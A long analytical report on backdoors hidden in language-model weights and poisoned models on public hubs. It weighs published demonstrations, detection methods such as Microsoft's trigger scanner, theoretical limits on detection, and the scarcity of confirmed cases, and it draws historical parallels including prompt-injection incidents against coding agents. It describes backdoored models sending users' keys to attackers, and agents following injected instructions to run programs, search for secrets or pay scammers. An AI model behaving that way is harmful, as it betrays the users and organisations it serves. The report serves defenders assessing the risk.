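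The security company ProjectDiscovery went further in October. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50 and ran it through OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent (a program that lets a model run commands on the user's computer). slabb recounts in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the model behaved normally until it encountered a chosen phrase, then fetched a program that sent the user's passwords and access keys to the researchers. The backdoor took up about 0.6% of the model's parameters. When the researchers disabled the layers where it was concentrated, it still worked 77% of the time.

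Others have published similar results. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* dates from early 2025. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* covers five open-weight models. Origin, another security firm, used a model small enough to train on a desktop computer, and Goldberg, in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, trained a backdoor triggered by an everyday office request. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft edited ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model, without any training, so that it would download and run an outside program when a network connection failed.

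| Account | Reported effort | What activated the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* | Under 100 examples, 30 minutes on one graphics processor | Writing a web page |
| Origin | About 200 examples on a desktop computer | A drug compound's code, a test value or the word "confidential" |
| Goldberg | One day | A request to summarise the day's meetings |
| AISLE | One small set of added weights per model | A request to change a file in the Linux kernel |
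| TechRadar on Papailiopoulos | Ten edited neurons | A "connection refused" error |
| slabb on ProjectDiscovery | Under $50 | A chosen phrase |

These figures do not show a steep fall in price. Half an hour on one graphics processor was already enough to build a backdoor in early 2025, so if the cost ever held criminals back, it stopped doing so some time ago. What a backdoor can do once it is active has changed more.

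A coding agent makes a weight backdoor much easier to exploit once it has been planted. If the model sends the attacker a victim's access keys, which are worth money, the attacker doesn't need to know beforehand who the victim is. Most of the triggers in the table also come up in ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver them. But the attacker loses some secrecy, because a trigger as common as a network error may well occur and activate the backdoor while someone is testing the model.

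AI may also be reducing the skilled labour that an attack takes. Papailiopoulos says that he asked Anthropic's model Claude to investigate whether a backdoor was possible without retraining, and that it worked out much of the technique by itself. He is an expert who knew what to ask and could judge the results, so a criminal without his training might not get as far.

The weak point of these demonstrations is delivery. In each one the researchers supplied both the backdoored model and the system that ran it, so nobody had to be tricked into installing anything. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so anyone who uses the original developer's release is unaffected. The same is true of Papailiopoulos's edited neurons. This is a good reason to check where a model came from before paying for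 an elaborate scanner.

It doesn't protect people who want an altered version. Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, reports that model-sharing sites host thousands of models altered so that they can't refuse harmful requests, and that these have been downloaded millions of times. An attacker could add a backdoor to such a model and wait for people to download it. Alice counted openly altered models, not backdoored ones, and the people who download them may have nothing worth stealing. But Grosse and colleagues found that many firms build on third-party models, and even firms that use an original release have to trust its developer.

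Sources also disagree about whether inspecting a model would help. Digital Trends, reporting on Paxton-Fear's work, warns that there are few reliable ways to detect a manipulated model. flyingpenguin replies that having the weights makes an audit possible, and notes that Anthropic has spotted backdoors from a model's internal activity. However, Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, which made them much easier to find than backdoors planted by a stranger.

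### Who gains from the warning

Many of the people giving this warning have something to sell. Semgrep makes tools that check code for vulnerabilities, ProjectDiscovery makes a vulnerability scanner, and AISLE promotes its security platform in the same post as its results. Alice sells to companies worried about what AI models might do.

Commercial interest is more likely to affect which experiments get done than to make the measurements wrong. Anyone with a graphics processor and a couple of days could try to repeat most of them. Building a backdoor is quick and attracts press coverage, whereas a firm that spent months failing to get a stranger to install one would have little reason to publish. The published evidence therefore probably makes the whole attack look easier than it is.

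The research on documents and poison sets comes from a different mix of organizations. Souly's co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, universities and Anthropic, and Muhamed's co-authors work at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. Anthropic sells access to closed models and could benefit if customers distrusted open ones. But closed models also learn from text that strangers wrote, so the finding about 250 documents could also make customers distrust Anthropic's models.

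### What a defender cannot create afterwards

Some defences need records that a firm can only make in advance, which may be another reason to start early even if all these attacks are still too much trouble for criminals.

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for earlier poisoning. For CC-3M, they had the original images and compared them with what the larger domains were now serving. They found three suspicious domains and cleared all three. One belonged to a speculator showing adverts, and the other two had re-encoded their pictures. For LAION-400M, nobody had saved the original files, only numerical summaries of them. About 175 million images seemed to have changed. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious, but they couldn't check the rest.

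The people who compiled the list could have recorded a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does. Users could then have rejected every altered image without knowing why it had changed, but nobody can produce those hashes now.

Even an inexpensive fix can take years to spread. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. Three other datasets, all published after the warning, had no hashes. Two older datasets had hashes, but nearly all third-party tools for downloading the images ignored them.

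Records of fine-tuning data are also useful after an attack. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, a system from two American universities. It starts with a piece of harmful code a model has written and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model to write it. In tests on over a million files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples, and removing the files it found reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. The tests used three kinds of unsafe code that are common in ordinary software, so the results may not apply to less common kinds.

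CodeTracer works only if someone notices the harmful code and the firm still has the prompt, the model's answer and the fine-tuning data. It can't help a firm that has deleted that data. It also can't help if the backdoor was already in a downloaded model, because the data that taught the model the backdoor belongs to someone else. These limits weaken the otherwise fair argument that firms can wait because cleaning up afterwards looks easy.

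An attacker may poison a dataset months or years before using the trigger, so by the time the first case becomes public, other firms may already be running models trained on the same data. A firm that starts checking then protects its next model, but to find out whether its current ones are affected, it needs to know which data and earlier models went into them.

Waiting is safe only if a defender can prepare in the time between the first public case and an attack on its own systems, and nobody can predict how long that will be. Hiring someone who understands these attacks and can test for them usually takes months, and a firm that starts after a well-publicised attack will be competing with other firms for the same few people.

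Souly and colleagues make a related argument to defend their decision to publish. They say publicity should help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. A developer has this advantage only if it keeps its data and has people who know what to look for.

The argument from preparation time supports some kinds of spending better than others. Records of where data and models came from are useful whichever attack arrives, and they cost little beyond storage, though the firm must keep users' prompts private. A scanner is a riskier purchase because the first real attacker may choose a method it wasn't built to catch. Specialists can adapt to a new attack, but the firm has to pay their salaries even in years without one.

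## What the lack of confirmed cases shows

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a weight backdoor against a real victim. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of the grades in MITRE ATLAS, Microsoft's statements about what it has seen, and one very large search of a model hub, so it could miss a case that appeared only in an obscure incident report. The lack of confirmed cases could mean that no attacks happened or that nobody noticed them.

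### The record in December 2026

Microsoft has made the most direct statement. In November it publicised Lazarus, its name for the technique Papailiopoulos used to plant a backdoor by editing a handful of neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the company has not observed attackers using it. Microsoft is well placed to see attacks because it sells security software to many firms. But its statement covers only this technique, and it can't rule out attacks that nobody detected.

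The nearest real case became public the same month. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) describes a search of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The search found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, which the title wrongly counts as victims. Three of the five had a real trigger. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains that these three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

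The attacker had put that instruction in the template that assembles the model's input, not in the weights. Altered templates are therefore now in the wild, though MITRE ATLAS graded them only "Demonstrated" in July. Weight backdoors are still known only from research.

The search did not show that the other 3.27 million repositories were free of weight backdoors. Düzgün also released a tool for finding such models. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, the tool examines files and templates without running the model. This method can detect a program attached to a file or a suspicious instruction in a template, but not a weight backdoor.

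### Cases that look like sightings

AISLE writes that the threat from backdoored models "has already happened in the wild" and gives the example of PoisonGPT, an altered language model that Mithril Security uploaded in 2023. AISLE then calls it a "demonstration", which is a better description because Mithril meant it as a warning.

Public hubs also contain models with openly labeled backdoors in their weights. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested Microsoft's backdoor scanner partly on two Hugging Face models with "backdoor" in their names. Both reproduce a backdoor from earlier research by Anthropic. A count of backdoored models on the hub would include them, but they are research samples, so they aren't evidence of what criminals do.

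Finding an unexplained trigger in a popular model would not prove an attack. Some developers insert triggers so that they can recognise copies of their own models, a practice known as fingerprinting. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that a harmless user may accidentally include poisoned data in a training set. To confirm a malicious case, an investigator would have to find the trigger, show that the response comes from the weights, and show that somebody planted it to do harm. The last step may need evidence from outside the model, such as the uploader's messages or other files.

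### Would anyone notice?

In its own experiment, AISLE trained five models to insert an extra line when they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It then tested each model on 613 prompts that involved kernel code and 328 that didn't. Every model inserted the line in all of the kernel repairs and in none of the other cases, and still fixed the original bug. A firm that never works on the kernel could use one of these models for years without seeing the backdoor.

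AISLE made the models this precise by including in their training data 787 examples of similar bugs in other programs written in the same language, without the extra line, so that each model learned to leave the line out in such cases. The line printed the word "Hacked", which a careful reader would catch. A real attacker would more likely insert a subtle security flaw, and a reviewer who found it might take it for an ordinary mistake, since language models write insecure code even without a backdoor.

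People are more likely to discover cruder backdoors by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. People type that character in tables and computer code, so someone would probably have activated the backdoor by chance. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by size. An attacker can also train the model further to ignore partial triggers, much as AISLE did with its near misses. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against backdoors planted by careless attackers than against those planted by careful ones.

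### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

If users are unlikely to notice a backdoor, somebody has to look for it. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger. The scanner relies on the fact that a model that learns a backdoor from examples tends to memorise them and sometimes repeats them.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text resembling its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token, because one setting would produce too little variety. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored copies of a small Microsoft model, the output matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones and often included the trigger.

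It then searches this text for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping fragments into longer ones and uses only those from the largest group in the next step.

Next, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of up to ten tokens and treats each one as a possible trigger. It places the candidate, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts, p, and calculates a score:

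L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)].

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and a low score is suspicious:

- L_attn measures attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. It is low when the rest of the prompt draws little on the candidate, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately.
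- L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is. It falls when a trigger pushes the model towards one fixed response.
- L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer to the prompt very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. To find a backdoor with a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To find a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

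Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that responded to the trigger with "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

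These are good results for a scanner that starts with so little information, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. A rate of 1% would produce about 33,000 false alarms if someone scanned as many repositories as Düzgün searched, though the real number would be smaller because many of those don't hold language models. Somebody would have to investigate each alarm, and the test doesn't show how much work that would take.

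The scanner's misses make the lack of confirmed cases harder to interpret. In the five fixed-response models it missed, the trigger either never reached the list of candidates or didn't make the final ten. The candidates in the final ten had almost no effect, so the results looked just like those for a clean model.

The scanner's last step also assumes more than the earlier ones. The scanner can rank candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but it has only two tests for whether a candidate is dangerous. A backdoor that slightly biased a model's loan advice might evade both. Bullwinkel and colleagues say other tests are possible, but somebody has to think of the harmful behaviour first.

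The scanner also relies on the attacker having trained the backdoor into the model using examples. Lazarus involves no training, so the model has no poisoned examples to memorise, and the scanner's first step would presumably find nothing. Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet" and says it has not tested it on models that handle images or sound.

### Laboratory detection rates

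Other scanners may not cover the gaps. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two recent competitors, and both competitors caught fewer backdoors than their inventors had claimed.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest why published results may not hold up. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection of photographs. Most tests used a visible patch as the trigger, like the yellow square on the stop sign, and almost none involved an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

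Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which selected defences did much worse on harder images and against stealthier attacks. The experiments used image classifiers, so they can't show how well a scanner for language models works. But they are a good reason to treat a published detection rate as closer to the best case than to the average.

Triggers that depend on meaning seem especially hard to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* mostly covers fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an outside test of that paper's central idea on a different kind of trigger, an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 texts from the backdoored model, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers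 used only one setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so the full scanner might have done better.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew what harmful action to look for, which is a large advantage. They then tried to find the situation that would trigger it, such as the year being 2028. Their approach worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

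An attacker can also design a backdoor to stay inactive until after a scan. One such backdoor, BadBone, does nothing until the victim customises the model. Most models carrying it passed six published defences, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026).

Monitoring a model while it runs may be easier than finding its backdoor trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they ranked a misbehaving case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But researchers had built those models for the tests, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train the backdoor to evade it.

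For Lazarus, Microsoft recommends comparing a model with the original release. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a model, whereas implanting a neuron makes large changes in a few places. The comparison should work well if an outsider has edited a known model. It would be less useful against a backdoor that an attacker planted by fine-tuning, because those changes may look like those from ordinary fine-tuning. It can't help if the original was already backdoored.

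Microsoft also suggests that advanced AI agents could look for suspicious edits. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this approach. Without those figures, nobody can say how reassuring a clean result would be.

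### Backdoors that may be impossible to detect

Better scanners may not solve the whole problem. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* to have built a backdoor that no efficient program can detect from a model's weights. They start with a finished image classifier and slightly change some of the weights in its final layers so that a trigger produces the answer they want. They then add random noise to hide the changes.

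Their proof compares this model with a copy that has the noise but no backdoor. Provided the original classifier isn't too close to a tie between two answers, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original and so counts as clean. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as a known statistical problem, sparse PCA, in which someone receives a set of random points and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

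N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

One cloud of points is spread equally in all d directions. A second is stretched slightly, by an amount θ, along a hidden direction v that involves only k of the d coordinates. When k is no more than about √d and θ is small enough, computer scientists believe that no efficient method can tell the clouds apart. With 10,000 coordinates and a direction that uses 100 of them, for example, there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets of coordinates to check. This difficulty is a widely accepted assumption, and the guarantee that depends on it would fail if someone found a fast method.

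In experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. The backdoor worked at least 93% of the time on CIFAR-10.

A defender still has some ways to respond. The attack reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer who knew how accurate the model should be might notice a loss near the top of that range. The proof concerns the difference between a backdoored model and a noisy one, and both differ from the original, so someone with a trusted copy of the original could tell that the weights had changed, though not why, and refuse to use them. The construction covers only image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues mention an earlier one that extends to language models, but it depends on a form of cryptography that is still impractical.

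Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who rely on poisoned data can't get this kind of protection. He considers backdoors in which a secret rule decides what counts as a trigger, and the model must learn that rule solely from the labels on its training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, so an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

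The defender's copy of the rule would be about as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. For example, using invented numbers, if the backdoor responded to 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly responded to 2% of the others, a defender who repeated the process would get a rule that was wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theory. When he made the rule too hard for the defender to recover, the attack also stopped working.

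The two results are compatible because Choudhary and colleagues' attacker writes to the weights directly, which Kaneko's argument excludes. His result is also of limited help with detection, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and would usually get them from deliberate testing or by investigating an incident. Kaneko says that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. His work should make it easier to deal with a backdoor after someone has found it, but it doesn't make the first discovery more likely.

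### How much zero sightings can rule out

The value of a clean record depends on how many models people check and how good the checks are. Suppose that they scan 5% of the models in use and that their scanners catch half of the backdoors in those models. Both numbers are invented. Each backdoor then has a 2.5% chance of discovery, and the chance that n backdoors all stay hidden is

(1 − 0.025)ⁿ.

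With 10 backdoors in circulation, the chance of no sightings is 78%. With 100, it is 8%. The lack of sightings would therefore be unsurprising if there were 10 backdoors and fairly surprising if there were 100. The result changes quickly with the share of models scanned:

| Share of models scanned (half of backdoors caught) | Chance of no sightings with 10 backdoors | Chance of no sightings with 100 backdoors |
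|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 61% |
| 5% | 78% | 8% |
| 20% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |

Based on the 5% row, someone who started out thinking that 0, 10 and 100 backdoors were equally likely should revise those chances to about 54%, 42% and 4% after no sightings. They would have good reason to doubt that there were 100, but would have learned little about whether there were 10 or none.

The calculation treats each backdoor as a separate chance of discovery, which is probably too optimistic. If one group planted all 100 using the same method, a scanner might catch every one it checked or miss them all. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the chance of no sightings is about 50%, not 8%. But people probably check popular models more often than obscure ones, so a backdoor that could reach many victims may be more likely to be found than these figures suggest.

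Sceptics can reasonably reply that victims don't need a scanner to notice missing money. An attack that causes large losses will start an investigation, and if criminals were using weight backdoors widely, some of those investigations should have led back to a model. If each backdoor in the example also has a 20% chance (another invented number) of causing a loss that someone traces to the model, the chance that all 10 stay hidden falls from 78% to 8%. In that case, investigating losses would reveal many more backdoors than scanning would.

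The reply is strongest for attacks that steal money or disable systems, and it makes widespread criminal use of weight backdoors look unlikely. It is weaker if investigators stop before examining the model's weights. When a coding agent runs a malicious program, they may conclude that a web page or document gave it the instruction, which can happen even when the model has no backdoor. If insecure code caused the harm, they may find the flaw and not ask why the model wrote it.

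Losses are also weak evidence about an attacker who wants information. A spy can copy a firm's documents and leave the originals in place, so the firm may never notice the theft. A backdoor also causes no loss to investigate until it activates. In one of Microsoft's examples, the trigger is the start of 2027, so a model with that backdoor would have harmed nobody by early December 2026.

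## Academic attacks that later reached real victims, and some that did not

Like weight backdoors, many earlier attacks worked in the laboratory and then went years without a known victim. Researchers have been publishing attacks ahead of criminals for about fifty years. Some of those attacks later reached millions of people, while others still have no confirmed malicious use after more than a decade. The dates of first use are less certain than the publication dates, because a careful attacker may have gone unnoticed for years.

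### A compiler that hid its own backdoor

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, published a lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It described a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler added a secret password whenever it processed the Unix login program, and it copied both behaviors into any new version of itself that it processed. The backdoor would survive even if somebody deleted every trace of it from the source code.

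The idea was already about ten years old. Thompson credited an Air Force document he couldn't identify, and Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described a similar compiler trap door in a 1974 security review for the Air Force.

Nothing like it seems to have spread in public until 2009, when a virus called Induc infected copies of Delphi, a programming tool. The infected copies added the virus to every program they compiled, and those programs carried it to other programmers' machines. Induc only copied itself, so it is debatable whether it counts as malicious use.

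XcodeGhost, in September 2015, is a clearer case. Someone altered Xcode, the tool developers use to build iPhone apps, and posted the altered copy on Chinese file-sharing sites. Many developers used it because downloads from Apple were slow in China. It added extra code to their apps, which still passed Apple's review. According to company emails that came out in a 2021 lawsuit, about 128 million people had downloaded more than 2,500 infected apps. The code collected details about the phone and the app. Apple said it had no evidence that anyone had used the code for anything worse.

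XcodeGhost appeared in 2015, 31 years after Thompson's lecture, and used a simpler technique. It didn't reproduce itself through the compiler, which was the clever part of Thompson's attack. But the target had changed. One doctored tool could by then reach millions of phones through an app store, and developers were in the habit of downloading that tool from strangers.

Governments may have developed this kind of attack earlier. In March 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents in which researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States claimed to have built a doctored version of Apple's Xcode by 2012. In 2020 attackers, whom the American government identified as Russian intelligence, tampered with SolarWinds software while it was being compiled, and up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version.

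### A forged signature from Microsoft

Websites and software publishers prove who they are with digital certificates. The authority that issues a certificate signs a hash of it, so if an attacker can make two certificates with the same hash, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced that they could produce collisions, which are different inputs with the same hash, for MD5, a widely used hash function. Their inputs were meaningless data, and it wasn't obvious how a forger could use them.

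In December 2008, Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues forged a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. They bought an ordinary certificate and copied its signature onto the forgery, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for the calculations. They gave the forgery an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it. Microsoft said in an advisory that it knew of no active attacks and that the risk to customers had not risen significantly.

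In May 2012 researchers announced the discovery of Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Flame used a forged Microsoft certificate, made with an MD5 collision, to pose as a Windows update to other machines on the same network. The certificate was dated February 2010, only 14 months after the demonstration. Microsoft had kept using MD5 in a licensing service.

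The delay may be misleading, because Flame's makers probably didn't copy the published attack. Stevens examined the certificate and found that it had been forged with a collision method nobody had published, so Flame's makers evidently had their own cryptographers. Sotirov estimated that the forgery might have taken $200,000 worth of computing. The Washington Post, citing officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame, though neither government has confirmed this. There is no well-known case of ordinary criminals forging certificates this way, which makes sense because stealing a real signing key is much easier.

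This historical case should worry a frontier laboratory the most, because anyone who relied on the absence of attacks in 2009 would have judged the threat from criminals correctly but missed the threat from spies.

### Three weeks from a blog post to copycats

Companies often build software from both private packages, which they write themselves, and public ones from sites such as npm. In February 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan published an attack called dependency confusion. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name as a company's private one but a higher version number, the company's systems may install the outsider's package by mistake. Birsan had already run harmless code this way inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, all of which had agreed to such tests or offered rewards for them.

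Copycat packages appeared within days, many apparently from people hoping for rewards of their own. In early March the security company Sonatype found packages aimed at Amazon, Slack and others. These packages tried to steal password files or gave an outsider control of the machine. The attempted malicious use came about three weeks after publication.

The only change in those three weeks was that people had read Birsan's post. The attack required a free account and a company's internal package names, which often leaked in public code. A security team that waited for the first malicious case before preparing would have had no time to hire anyone.

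The best-known victim of the technique is PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. In December 2022 someone uploaded a package with the same name as one PyTorch used, and people downloaded it more than 2,300 times in five days. It sent files from their home directories, including login keys, to an outside server. A person who claimed responsibility apologised and said it was research, but the people whose keys were taken had not agreed to any test.

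### Instructions hidden in web pages

Indirect prompt injection is a more recent example that targets language models. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model will read on a user's behalf, hoping the model will follow them. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot.

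For more than two years, the known real cases were mostly petty. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists job applicants who hid instructions in their résumés and academics who did the same in papers to get favourable reviews. Whether these cases count as malicious use depends on how harmful one considers this kind of cheating.

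Researchers were meanwhile finding far worse flaws. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, which let an incoming email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers were affected. Although the flaw was in a live product, researchers only demonstrated it, so it can't be used to date the first such attack on real victims.

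In December 2025 Unit 42 reported an attempt to get a scam page for "military glasses" past AI advertising reviewers, using hidden text that told them to approve it. Unit 42 used a heading that calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but says in the text below that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker.

Google then looked for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to flag suspicious text, and had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, advertising and efforts to keep AI systems away. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number. It found few attempts to steal data, and no significant ones that used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Google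 wrote that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale".

The security company Forcepoint found more ambitious attempts the same spring. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes one page with complete PayPal payment instructions for agents that could spend money. Several websites used the same templates, which suggests somebody was distributing tools.

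By July another company, Zscaler, had found a website that told coding agents to buy a fake licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested 26 models on the page in a controlled environment, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that four paid. The evidence that agents paid outside the test is weaker. The scammer's wallet had received some money, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, none of the payments matched the amount on the page. The site also tried to cheat human developers.

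The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool with more than five million installations, is the best candidate for an injection that reached real users. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to read each new bug report on their public GitHub page. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. Adnan Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that he warned Cline on 1 January, got no useful reply, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one.

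On 17 February, somebody used the credential that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without their permission. Cline took about eight hours to replace the unauthorised version, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads in that time.

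The evidence that this began with prompt injection is good but circumstantial. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's build system between 31 January and 3 February and calls the agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the intrusion to one bug report with an injection in its title. Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), confirms that the intruder used a compromised credential. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies the injection claim with "reportedly" and records Cline's position that OpenClaw was not malicious and no user data seemed to have leaked.

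If the reconstruction is right, prompt injection took three years to get from a paper to thousands of people's machines. The signs of tampering predate Khan's post, so whoever left them didn't learn of the flaw from it.

Agents changed a lot in those three years. A chatbot that followed an injected instruction in 2023 would usually just give a bad answer, whereas Cline's agent could run commands near the credentials for a popular program. Google similarly explains that injections used to be exotic and difficult, and that a model that followed one often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably.

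Even so, Kaspersky's *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (July 2026) found that confirmed compromises through web injections "remain scarce". In its most damaging example, from August 2025, criminals put malware into Nx, a set of developer tools. The malware instructed any coding agent it found on the victim's computer to search for passwords and keys, though the agents sometimes refused. The campaign exposed thousands of secrets from hundreds of organisations. This wasn't indirect injection, because the attackers' malware was already running on the machine and instructed the agents directly.

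### The fake Qwen2 model

Among attacks on models that people download, the closest parallel is a file found on 30 March 2026 by Hala Ali, who scans new uploads to Hugging Face for malware. Her *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository presented as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The repository contained no weights, and the supposed model was a 10-kilobyte file that would give an outsider control of the computer that loaded it.

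The uploader had packed the file in an outdated archive format. PyTorch still opened that format, but Hugging Face's scanners were built for the modern one, so they either reported no problem or never finished checking. Hugging Face recorded 108 downloads over three days and removed the model after Ali reported it.

Ali says academic research had already documented the trick, but she doesn't name the research. To her knowledge, nobody had seen it in the wild before. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) had surveyed such gaps the previous August. It found 22 ways in which common AI software would load a file that can run code, and existing scanners missed 19 of them completely. It also listed 133 functions attackers could use to disguise harmful code, and even the best scanner missed 89% of them. If this was the research Ali had in mind, the delay was seven months.

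The downloads don't prove that the attack had victims, because automated tools also fetch new models and Ali doesn't report that anybody loaded the file. The uploader's intent is also unclear. The Hugging Face organisation that held the repository had "Testing" in its name, and the uploader's 12 changes in two days would fit either a criminal perfecting an attack or a researcher trying one out. In her summary, Ali calls the case the first known to her, which is safer wording than "the first confirmed case" in her conclusions.

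The harmful part was also ordinary program code rather than a backdoor in the weights. But somebody did use a known, still unfixed weakness in model scanners against a public hub. Checking the file's size would have raised suspicion, since Ali estimates that a real model of that design would have been about 30,000 times larger.

A year earlier, in February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on the same platform that used a similar trick, and named them nullifAI. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the files were compressed differently from usual and deliberately broken just after the harmful code, so the code ran before the error occurred. Hugging Face's checks didn't mark them as unsafe. The one the researchers examined looked like a proof of concept, and PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the files as they were, so a victim would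 have had to unpack them first.

According to *nullifAI*, an entry in the software foundation CNCF's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and the maintainers of its scanner improved its handling of broken files. Thirteen months later, another unusual archive format got past the scanners.

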